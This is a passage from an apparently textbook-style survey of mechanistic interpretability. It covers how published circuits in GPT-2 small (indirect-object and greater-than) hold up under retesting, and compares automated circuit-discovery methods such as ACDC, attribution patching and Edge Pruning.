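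Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks every route from h to r that passes through another head but leaves routes through MLPs open. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

With the logits as receiver, three heads, the name movers, stood out because patching them lowered the logit difference, and two, the negative name movers, because patching them raised it. To check that the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They then took the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the S-inhibition heads. The values of those heads led to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and the keys of the induction heads led to the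 previous-token heads.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

F(C) is the average logit difference when only the circuit C is intact, and F(M) is that of the whole model. Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with the same template but three different names. They left all the MLPs on. If all MLPs after the first are ablated, the model gives the wrong name a logit 1.1 higher than the right one. The circuit is therefore sufficient only together with MLPs that nobody has explained.

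**Faithfulness** is |F(M) − F(C)|. For the 26 heads it was 0.46, so the circuit kept 3.10 of the original 3.56, or 87 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also tried a "naive" circuit with half as many heads, which did even better on this criterion. It has 13 heads, with no negative or backup heads and fewer induction and duplicate-token heads, and its F differed from the model's by only 0.1. The smaller circuit is better on sufficiency and size, so the case for the larger one rests on **completeness**, the requirement that F(C) and F(M) stay close when the same heads are removed from both. Wang and colleagues tried removing random sets, whole groups, and sets built up greedily to make the incompleteness score as large as possible. The 26-head circuit did well on the random sets and whole groups, where the naive one failed. Both circuits failed on the greedy sets, which had scores of up to 3.09,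 or 87 per cent of the behaviour to be explained. One of these sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and Wang and colleagues could not say why that combination mattered.

For **minimality**, in the loose sense described earlier, each head v in the circuit needs some set K of other circuit heads for which

|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|

is large. Take one of the S-inhibition heads, and let K be the other three. The circuit without K has a logit difference of 1.01, and removing the fourth head as well reduces this to 0.24. The score is 0.77, or 22 per cent of F(M). The weakest backup heads score about 1 per cent, which Wang and colleagues accept as enough. That is a generous standard, and the freedom to choose K makes it easier still to meet. Because the formula takes the absolute value, it also admits heads that make the circuit worse at the task. Once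 one negative name mover is gone, removing the other raises the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07. This makes sense if the aim is to describe the model, but it is a different aim from finding the smallest part that can do the task.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. When they removed all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They then used path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads had taken over. They kept the eight heads with the largest effects, using a 2 per cent cut-off that they acknowledged was arbitrary. Four of these behave much like name movers. The other four vary, and one tends to copy the subject instead.

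The name movers are therefore not necessary in the whole network, but they are necessary in the 13-head circuit, which contains no other heads whose function is to copy a name. Because the circuit suffices without any backups, we would wrongly predict from it that the model fails without its name movers.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the effect again. In their set-up, which sets ablated heads to zero, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28 from 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added up. Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head to any method that examines heads one at a time in the intact model. Their own method therefore scores each head u by

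E(effect of ablating u once the name movers are gone) − E(effect of ablating u while they are present),

where E is the average squared change in the logits, weighted by the probabilities the intact model gives to each word, after subtracting any shift that all words share. An irrelevant head scores about zero, and so does a head that matters equally in both conditions.

This score separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other trios of heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the score doesn't merely reflect the amount of damage. Adding the heads it selected to an incomplete circuit roughly halved the incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24. The method works only if the analyst already knows which heads to remove first.

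It isn't clear why models have backups. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. Some of the repair comes from the negative name movers. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), these heads attend to a name because the name movers have already promoted it, and then lower its logit. Without the name movers they have less to suppress, which raises the logit difference. The name movers' output also normally draws the backup heads' attention away from names, so the backup heads attend to names more when the name movers are ablated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that later components compensate for ablated heads in several families of models and on ordinary training text. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. Backups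 are therefore a problem for ablation studies in general, not only for studies of this circuit.

### How solid is 87 per cent?

Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied how they tested it. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of edges between heads at particular words, but tested it by ablating whole nodes. Ablating edges, which fits the description better, gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100 per cent. Replacing the ablated nodes' outputs with values from single corrupted sentences, instead of averages, lowered the node-based score. Scores were also consistently lower when the test ignored positions and treated each head the same way at every word. The score rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages, and it was higher when the subject came first ("John and Mary") than when it came second.

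The score also depends on whether one averages the logit differences before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the network's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 0.1), or 98 per cent. Taking percentages first gives 75 and 1,000, with an average of 538. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which is safer but can hide large errors that cancel out. Miller and colleagues found scores of tens of thousands of per cent on individual sentences. These outliers are not very informative, since they can arise whenever the network's own logit difference is close to zero. But scores also varied widely across the middle half of the sentences, which is more serious because it means the circuit matches the model on average but not on many particular sentences.

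Miller and colleagues recommend testing with edge ablation if the circuit consists of edges, and testing only at particular words if the circuit specifies them. They don't conclude that one method is right. For the other choices, such as zero or mean ablation, researchers have to say which task they mean. The 87 per cent figure is correct for the test that produced it, but it depends on that test as well as on the 26 heads.

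### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

A percentage is also hard to judge without a comparison. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the usual criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two were the true circuits of networks compiled from short programs with a tool called Tracr. One of these networks, described earlier, calculates the share of x's in a string, and the other reverses a sequence. The other four circuits came from trained models: the indirect-object circuit and circuits that continue a repeated sequence (induction), complete a year with a later year (greater-than), and name the next parameter in a Python function's documentation (docstring).

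Three strict tests ask whether a circuit is ideal:

- **Equivalence.** On each input, see whether the circuit or the full model scores higher. If the two are equally good, each should win about half the time, and Shi and colleagues allowed anything from 40 to 60 per cent.
- **Independence.** Remove the circuit and see whether the remaining network's scores still vary with those of the full model. If the circuit contained everything relevant, they should not. To get a p-value, shuffle the scores many times and count how often the shuffled data show a stronger dependence than the real data.
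- **Minimality.** Add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes. Thousands of repetitions show what removing a useless edge looks like. A real edge fails if removing it doesn't stand out from this background.

The compiled circuits passed all three tests. They were bound to pass equivalence, because their output is identical to the network's, but their passing the other two shows that those tests can detect a true circuit. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed all three. The docstring circuit failed equivalence and independence. The paper contradicts itself on that circuit's minimality, listing a pass in the main results but reporting in an appendix that fewer than half of the edges could be distinguished from useless ones.

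The indirect-object circuit beat the full model on only 24 per cent of sentences, as we'd expect from a circuit that keeps 87 per cent of the logit difference. This was still the best result among the four trained models; the others scored 3 to 10 per cent. The independence test gave a p-value of 0.01, so useful information remains in the network after the circuit is removed. When testing minimality, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the circuit's edges with little loss. Faithfulness rose and fell as they removed edges, probably because some edges belong to heads that lower the right answer's logit.

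Passing a strict test, equivalence or independence, is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes if the data fail to show a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss one. They also ran more lenient tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90 per cent of the network's edges. A random circuit can fail by missing one vital edge, but the result does rule out that the 26 heads are an arbitrary selection.

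A second lenient test was less informative. Removing the indirect-object circuit did more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size, as it should. But when the removed parts' values were replaced with values copied from corrupted sentences, removing the circuit also did more harm than removing the entire network. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

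### The sentences where circuit and model differ most

A circuit can do well on average and still fail badly on particular inputs. To find such inputs, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) ran the circuit on a million pairs of sentences, using one sentence in each pair as the input and the other to supply the values for everything outside the circuit. It then calculated the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's. If the model were certain of the right name, a divergence of d would mean that the circuit gave that name a probability of e⁻ᵈ.

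When the two sentences had the same place and object, the average divergence for the indirect-object circuit was 0.59, equivalent to a probability of 55 per cent. The worst was 8.83, equivalent to about 1 in 6,800. The greater-than circuit did much better, averaging 0.08 with a maximum of 0.60.

In one of the worst cases, the prompt describes Stephen and Jacob having fun at a house and Jacob giving a necklace to someone. The model correctly predicts "Stephen", but the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob". This is a failure by Wang and colleagues' own measure as well as by KL divergence. A large KL divergence alone would not count against them, because they never claimed to match the full output distribution.

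When the place and object could also differ, the average divergence rose to 5.15, equivalent to a probability of 0.6 per cent. In several of the worst cases, the circuit gave "them" the highest probability. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso consider this a fair test because the published explanation gives no role to places or objects. It is harsher than the original test, though, because values copied from a sentence about a drink add misleading information that an average would blur. The result still shows that something outside the 26 heads responds to the place or object and can affect the answer.

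The circuit did especially badly on sentences that mention a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts. This is still a guess, because nobody has identified those components, the data contained only eight objects, and four of the ten worst pairs involved a basketball.

To bound the 99th percentile of the divergence, we can draw 1,049 independent samples, sort them by divergence, and take the value 99.5 per cent of the way up. With 95 per cent probability, the true 99th percentile is no higher than this value. No number of samples gives a similar bound on the maximum, which is the divergence on the worst input.

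### Right answers without the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name in fewer than 1 per cent of sentences. A circuit that always chose correctly would therefore agree with the model more than 99 per cent of the time, even if it worked quite differently. Zhang, Geng and colleagues avoided this problem in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) by measuring agreement separately for the model's right and wrong answers. With mean ablation, the 26-head circuit reproduced 99.5 per cent of the right answers but only 15.2 per cent of the errors. There are only two names to choose from, so the circuit gave the right answer in the other 84.8 per cent of cases where the model fails.

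The gap between errors and correct answers remained when Zhang and colleagues compared cases on which the model was equally unsure, so it cannot be explained only by errors being close calls that a small disturbance could change. They then searched for omitted heads that would restore the errors, and added 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence to the circuit. On 26,000 new sentences, of which the model got 225 wrong, the original circuit reproduced 32 of the errors and the extended one reproduced 169. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Neither adding the same number of random heads nor adding a general bias towards the wrong name achieved this.

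This is strong evidence that the 26 heads explain how GPT-2 small succeeds at the task but leave out much of why it fails. The size of the circuit also depends heavily on the behaviour to be explained. Reproducing the errors takes dozens of additions, while a narrower test needs very few heads. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) used pairs of sentences that differ only in which name is repeated and therefore call for different answers. With a pass mark of 0.9, the smallest set of heads in GPT-2 small had three members. No smaller set can pass, since the best single head scored 0.073 and the best pair 0.466. In five retrained versions of the model, two or three heads were enough even at 0.95. These sets are cardinally minimal for that test, which no one can claim of the 26, but they don't replace the 26 because the test is different.

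### Variants of one task

Miller and colleagues' finding about name order suggests that the model may use somewhat different circuits for different versions of the task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different templates activate distinct circuits, and recommends searching each template separately. Some of the variation comes from the search itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeated automatic searches on resampled data for several models and tasks. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. At that value, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. A difference between templates is therefore evidence of distinct circuits only if it is larger than the difference between two samples from one template.

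Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, a paper from the ACL conference, treats such shifts as a property worth measuring. Instead of deciding which edges belong to a circuit, Sun gives every edge e a score c(e), the average change in the performance measure when that edge alone is ablated. The list of all scores is a "soft circuit". To compare two variants of a task, Sun ranks the edges by score in each and calculates Spearman's rank correlation,

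ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of edges. If there are four edges and two neighbours in the ranking swap places, the sum is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Two soft circuits are α-equivalent if their correlation is at least α. A model is ε-circuit stable if the average correlation between randomly drawn variants is above ε for every way of dividing up the task that the researcher considers.

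Sun tested this on Gemma-2-2B, a model with more than 79,000 edges, using 64 variants of addition, one for each pairing of number lengths from one to eight digits. At α = 0.6 the variants formed about five families, including one for numbers of equal length, one for a longer first number and one for a longer second number. Gemma was generally more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 per cent, whereas a model that had fully learned that order doesn't matter in addition should treat the last two families alike.

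The number of families depends heavily on the threshold α. At α = 0.4 there is only one, and as α approaches 1 every variant forms its own family. Sun also ablates edges one at a time in the whole network, which can miss spare paths like those of the backup heads. The match between circuit families and accuracy is only a correlation, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that Sun did not test whether the differences in structure lead to differences in function. It also describes earlier work in which the components for the indirect-object task changed during training and varied with model size, while the algorithm stayed the same.

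### What the original claims still support

Wang and colleagues claimed that their circuit does most of the task, and reported that it fails the hardest completeness test. The retests are consistent with that claim for typical sentences and the ablation method Wang and colleagues chose. They don't support using the 26 heads in place of the model on any given sentence, and the exact list of heads and edges may need revision. The roles of the groups of heads have held up better. Even the heads that Zhang and colleagues added produced some errors by changing what the S-inhibition heads and name movers attend to.

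The roles also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives away the drink. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. As they note, someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

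*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that the circuit outperforms the full model on sentences where "Mary" appears twice. This is because the circuit's duplicate-token heads receive input only from the second "John", so they can't detect that "Mary" is also repeated, whereas in the full model they can. Adding ten edges that give those heads and the previous-token heads access to the second "Mary" brought the circuit's performance close to the model's without any new heads.

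## The greater-than circuit and automatic search

Path patching can find a circuit, but the researcher has to choose every receiver and judge every result. Since 2023 several groups have automated this search, and many of them have tested their methods on the same task. The model, again GPT-2 small, must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with two digits greater than 32. Researchers had already worked out a circuit for this task by hand, so we can compare the circuits found automatically with that one and with one another.

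### The hand-made circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, varied the noun, the century and the start year. They measured the behaviour by the probability difference:

(total probability of the two-digit years after the start year) − (total probability of the other two-digit years).

GPT-2 small scored 81.7 per cent. A model that always answered 99 would score 100 per cent, so Hanna and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the years just before and just after the start year. The later year was 6.0 percentage points more likely on average, so the model does respond to the start year.

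For path patching they used corrupted sentences in which the start year always ends in 01. Almost any year is a valid answer to such a sentence, so a patched component no longer carries information about which years come too early. Seven attention heads and four MLPs stood out:

1. The heads, in layers 5 to 9, look back from the end of the sentence at "32" and copy it there.
2. MLP 8 works mainly through the MLPs after it. Patching its direct path to the output cost 14 per cent of performance, while patching its indirect paths cost 39 per cent.
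3. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after 32.
4. MLP 11 does the same, but mostly for the first 50 years or so.

No single neuron in these MLPs can make the comparison. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern over the possible answers, which its activation only strengthens or weakens, but the correct pattern changes with the start year. The summed outputs of the ten most important of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons, however, produce roughly the right pattern.

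To test sufficiency, Hanna and colleagues gave the corrupted sentence to everything outside the circuit. The probability difference was 72.7 per cent, about 89 per cent of the original. This test left intact everything that feeds the seven heads, so it shows that the circuit is sufficient from the heads onwards, not from the input. In the reverse test, with only the circuit corrupted, the probability difference fell to −36.6 per cent. The circuit as a whole is therefore necessary in the whole network, but the test doesn't show whether each part is necessary or whether a smaller circuit would be sufficient.

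The circuit also works on related tasks. It recovered 88.9 per cent of performance on price ranges ("from $ 1732 to $ 17") and 67.8 per cent on rising sequences of years. Adding one MLP and two heads raised the second figure to 90.3 per cent. When a prompt gives the year a war ended and the model has to fill in the year it started, GPT-2 small mistakenly predicts a later year because it uses the same circuit.

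### Greedy removal

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It starts with the whole network and tries to remove each edge in turn, working backwards from the output:

```
H = all edges of the network
for each node v, from the output back to the input:
    for each edge e that enters v:
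        if D(H without e) − D(H) < τ:
            remove e from H
return H
```

D(H) is the average KL divergence between the network's output and the output of H when every edge outside H carries its value from the corrupted sentence. The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a higher value gives a smaller circuit. τ limits how much each removal can add to the divergence, but it doesn't set a tolerance for the finished circuit. For example, a thousand removals that each add 0.001 pass any threshold above 0.001, yet together they add 1.

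The order of removal can also change the result. Suppose three edges a, b and c enter the output node, which computes min(1, a + b + c). They carry 1, 0.5 and 0.5 on the original input, so the full network outputs 1, and they all carry 0 on the corrupted input. For simplicity, let D be 1 minus the output, and let τ be 0.1.

| Order | First step | Second step | Third step | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
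| a, b, c | Without a the output is still 1: remove | Without b it falls to 0.5: keep | Without c it falls to 0.5: keep | {b, c} |
| b, c, a | Without b the output is still 1: remove | Without c it is still 1: remove | Without a it falls to 0: keep | {a} |

Both circuits are sufficient and subset-minimal, but only {a} is cardinally minimal. Hadad and colleagues proved that, in general, a greedy search guarantees only weaker kinds of minimality. Conmy and colleagues found that the order in which ACDC visited the heads affected their results on one task, and that in a toy transformer with an OR gate, ACDC kept only one of the gate's two inputs.

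For the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the hand-made circuit, and they covered all five types of component that Conmy and colleagues distinguished in it. But their version of the hand-made circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them. Hanna and colleagues had mostly described the circuit's components, so Conmy and colleagues had to decide which edges between them to count. They left out many edges from early layers, which would otherwise have made up more than half of the circuit.

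They then varied τ and used the AUROC to measure how well the search separated the 262 edges from the rest. They did the same for subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components to keep:

| Ablation | Measure that guides the search | ACDC | Subnetwork probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted sentence | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 |
| Corrupted sentence | Probability difference | 0.461 | 0.812 |
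| Zero | KL divergence | 0.701 | 0.163 |
| Zero | Probability difference | 0.491 | 0.639 |

A score below 0.5 is not necessarily worse than chance here, because Conmy and colleagues filled the gaps between measured points pessimistically. Still, the choice of measure and ablation matters more than the choice between the two methods. The 68-edge circuit came from a run guided by the probability difference, which is ACDC's worst setting in the table. So with the right threshold, a search can find a clean circuit even in a setting where it usually does poorly, but it is hard to know which threshold is right without a hand-made circuit to compare against.

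### Estimating the effect of every edge at once

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. *Edge attribution patching* avoids this by using the gradient, which tells us how fast the output measure changes when a value inside the network changes slightly. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score an edge from node u to node v as

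score = (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂v.

Here z is u's output on the original sentence, z′ is its output on the corrupted one, and ∂L/∂v is the gradient of the measure L with respect to the input of v. If z is 3, z′ is 1 and the gradient is 0.5, we estimate that patching the edge changes L by −1. Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of sentences give the scores of all edges. The method then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

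This is a first-order approximation, which treats L as a straight line between the original and the corrupted value. It fails when L curves between them. Suppose a single edge enters a node that computes min(1, x), and the edge carries 2 on the original sentence and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching the edge lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the function is flat at 2, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both 0. For a similar reason, the method can't use the KL divergence from the original output as its measure. That divergence is at its minimum of 0 before any patching, so every gradient is 0.

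Syed and colleagues checked the estimates against real patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the true effects. Attribution patching still matched hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues recommend using it first to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. On the documentation task, this combination did better than attribution patching alone.

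Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, deal with flat gradients by using integrated gradients, the method that scored atoms in the toxicity tests. They replace the single gradient with an average over m points on the way from the corrupted input x′ to the original input x:

score = (z′ − z) · (1/m) × Σ ∂L/∂v, with the gradient taken at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, m.

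They found that m = 5 is enough. If the edge value in the min(1, x) example grows linearly with the input, the five points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.4. Multiplying by −2 gives an estimated change of −0.8, close to the true −1.

The average also helps detect edges that matter when there are spare paths. In the three-edge example, removing any one edge leaves the output at 1, so the plain gradient and real one-at-a-time ablation both give a drop of zero for every edge. Integrated gradients include points where the sum is below 1, so they estimate a drop of 0.4 for edge a and 0.2 each for b and c.

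On the greater-than task, small circuits found with integrated gradients recovered about 10 percentage points more of the model's performance than those found with the plain gradient. Circuits found with real patching were not clearly better than either. The gaps were larger on other tasks. When GPT-2 small had to match a verb to its subject, the plain gradient method missed the edge from the input to the first MLP, and its circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges.

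Both methods found circuits whose nodes overlapped heavily with those of hand-made circuits, so Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov conclude that measuring overlap can't replace testing whether a circuit works. A circuit can contain 99 of 100 correct edges and still fail because the missing edge carries the input. Their conclusion also weakens Syed and colleagues' comparison of ACDC with attribution patching, which relied on overlap.

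### Learning which edges to keep

A third family of methods gives each part of the network a dial, called a mask, and lets training turn the dials. A mask of 1 leaves the part's original value in place, a mask of 0 replaces it with the corrupted value, and anything between mixes the two. The weights of the network don't change. Subnetwork probing, in the version Conmy and colleagues tested, puts masks on components and minimises

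loss = KL divergence + λ × (how much of the mask is still on).

A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. At the end, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the masks on edges instead. Node i then receives

Σ [ mask × original value + (1 − mask) × corrupted value ],

where the sum runs over all earlier nodes. An edge with an original value of 9, a corrupted value of 7 and a mask of 0.25 contributes 7.5. This intermediate stage matters because gradient descent needs masks that it can change in small steps. To make them end up near 0 or 1, Bhaskar and colleagues draw them from a random distribution that stretches slightly beyond this range, and clip whatever falls outside. They also set a target t for the share of edges to remove, compare it with the current share s, and minimise

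loss = KL divergence + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

The target rises during training. The two λs also rise while the circuit falls short of the target, which increases the pressure to remove edges.

In the three-edge example, with a simple penalty of 0.1 per edge, the loss is 0.3 for the full network, 0.2 for {b, c}, 0.1 for {a} and 1 for the empty circuit. Gradient descent can shrink b and c while it strengthens a, so the result doesn't depend on an order of removal. In a large network, gradient descent may still miss the best circuit, and the starting values of the masks can also affect the result. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with 12 random seeds on each of three tasks, including greater-than. The circuits were nearly identical in size and faithfulness, but their edges differed, with a Jaccard index of typically only 0.5 to 0.7 between pairs of circuits. Many different circuits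 therefore perform about equally well, and the random seed determines which one the method finds.

Edge Pruning's greater-than circuits were considerably more faithful than those found by ACDC and plain attribution patching, especially at small sizes. But one of its smallest circuits, with 99.77 per cent of the edges removed and about 75 left, had a probability difference of 43.7 per cent, while other studies report more than 80 per cent for the whole network. Although the set-ups differ, this suggests that a circuit about as small as ACDC's, which has 68 edges, captures the mechanism's main structure but loses much of the performance.

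### Cost and model size

Bhaskar and colleagues timed the three methods on the indirect-object task with 30 sentence templates. Each had one H100 graphics processor and had to remove 96.6 per cent of the edges:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
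| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Guessing at random between the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69, so ACDC's circuit did worse than guessing and the attribution circuit did far worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair to attribution patching, which can't use KL divergence to guide its search, and it omits the integrated-gradients version of the method. Attribution patching is still by far the fastest method on a small dataset. Edge Pruning takes a fixed number of training steps, so it takes barely longer on 100,000 examples than on 200.

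ACDC is too slow to be practical for large models. CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code, has about 3.9 million edges. Testing them all would take about 26 days at the speed the table gives for GPT-2 small. But CodeLlama-13B is more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 small, so each test would take longer and the whole search would take years.

Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, using 32 H100s for about 35 hours per circuit. The task was to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "(True and False) or True". When the prompt gave an instruction, a circuit of 1,041 edges got 79.25 per cent right, compared with 82 per cent for the whole model. When the prompt gave solved examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 edges got 87.25 per cent right, compared with 89.25 per cent for the model. Both circuits were nearly as accurate as the model, but the first gave a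 different answer from the model on 10 per cent of expressions. The indirect-object circuit also performed similarly to its model on average but differed from it on individual inputs.

Finding a circuit of this size does not explain how it works, and automatic search now scales better than interpretation of the circuits it finds. Bhaskar and colleagues worked out a plausible role for just two heads, which appear to combine "and" or "or" with the values on either side, and left the rest for future work.

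### A shared benchmark

Each of these comparisons used its own tasks, ablations and measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to standardise them. Its four tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. It doesn't include the greater-than task. Its models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the corrupted input for each example is fixed. Researchers can develop their methods on public data, but the leaderboard scores them on a private test set.

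The benchmark measures a circuit C by

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, N the whole network and ∅ the network with everything ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the network. Instead of picking one size, a method has to supply circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network to all of it. Plotting f against the size gives a curve and two scores:

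- CPR, the area under the curve, rewards circuits that perform well, and can reward a circuit for leaving out heads that push against the right answer.
- CMD, the area between the curve and the line f = 1, penalises a circuit for doing better than the network as well as for doing worse. The ideal is 0.

These scores give little weight to small circuits. Suppose method A reaches f = 1 with 1 per cent of the edges, method B needs 10 per cent, and each has f = 0 at every smaller size on the list. Joining the points with straight lines gives a CPR of 0.993 for A and 0.925 for B. A's circuit is ten times smaller, but its CPR is only 7 per cent higher because sizes above 10 per cent make up nine-tenths of the axis. The CMD separates them better, at 0.007 and 0.074. For finding a minimal circuit, the curve at small sizes is more informative than the total area.

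Mueller and colleagues found that attribution and mask-learning methods did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective additions in a later competition were combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes one entry that explored such combinations. These results fit the evidence from repeated searches, since if a single run returns one of many similar circuits, an edge that keeps appearing is a safer choice than one that appears once.

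### Searching for all minimal circuits

The methods so far return one circuit per run, even when several are sufficient. In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) try to find every subset-minimal circuit. They train a model to propose sets of components, and a test accepts or rejects each set as sufficient. If the reward depended only on passing the test, the full network would get the same reward as a minimal circuit. A penalty on size fixes that but favours the smallest circuit, so the search misses larger ones that are also subset-minimal.

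Their solution is to judge proposals as a group. They assume that adding components to a sufficient set never breaks it, so an accepted set also vouches for every larger set that contains it. Each proposal then earns credit for the sets that no other proposal in the group vouches for. Take a network with four components, which has 16 possible sets, and suppose that the test accepts {a}, {a, b} and {c, d}. If all sets count equally, the credits are:

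- {a} vouches for 8 sets. Five of these contain b or both c and d, so other proposals cover them, and its credit is 3.
- {a, b} vouches for 4 sets, all of which contain a, so its credit is 0.
- {c, d} vouches for 4 sets. Two of them contain a, so its credit is 2.

The redundant set receives no credit, but {c, d} does, even though it is larger than {a}. On problems with known answers, the method recovered most of the minimal sets, while methods that evaluated each proposal separately found at most a quarter of them.

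The XOR network violates the assumption, and networks with heads that make the right answer less likely can too. So when Tsui and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, they counted a circuit as minimal if no single component could be removed. This property, called local minimality, is weaker than the one the method was designed to find.

Searching over larger units also makes the problem easier, because there are fewer of them. In 2025, for example, Chowdhary and colleagues searched for minimally sufficient sets of attention heads. But a circuit made only of heads would explain the greater-than task poorly, because the heads pass on the start year and the MLPs do the comparing.

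### Features instead of heads and neurons

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire instead split the MLPs into much smaller units by training a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small. The transcoder is a second model that learns to imitate the MLPs using many features, only a few of which are active at any time. It had 589,824 features, of which about 79 were active at once. Its token accuracy was 59 per cent, so it only roughly approximates the original MLPs.

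Goodfire ran the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and built an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another and the output. For each of the ten most likely answers, the researchers took the 16 most influential features. They then changed the start year and recorded which answers each feature promoted.

The most influential features did favour later years, as the hand-made account would suggest. Others had no clear counterpart in it:

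- One feature responded only to start years from 6 to 14, and promoted answers from about 10 to 30.
- Another responded only to 11.
- A third promoted even years after odd ones. In ordinary text it was most active before the second half of a contrast, such as "pros and cons".
- Others promoted multiples of 5, or years ending in 2 when the start year ended in 1.
- One fairly influential feature did the opposite of the task and promoted small numbers.

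Goodfire describes this picture as somewhat less clean than that of Hanna and colleagues. The earlier study found a comparison spread over many neurons, while the features look partly like a collection of special cases. Hanna and colleagues left open whether the MLPs compute a general comparison or retrieve memorised answers for each start year, and the narrow features seem to support retrieval.

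The evidence for this is weak, though. Goodfire selected the features with a single prompt, so we would expect several to respond to years near 11, and averaging over many prompts might have removed some of the odd ones. A model trained to keep few features active may also split a smooth comparison into narrow pieces. For several features, the answers they promoted didn't match the text that activated them most. Goodfire also measured each feature's contribution to the output without ablating any of them, so we don't know which of these features, if any, would be sufficient for the task.

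## Circuits with proofs in small image classifiers

ACDC, attribution patching and mask learning all return circuits without showing that no smaller one exists, and researchers test these circuits only on sampled inputs. Results in complexity theory show that there are limits to how far a better search could go towards guaranteeing the smallest circuit. For small networks, software that proves properties of neural networks can check circuits beyond the sampled inputs.

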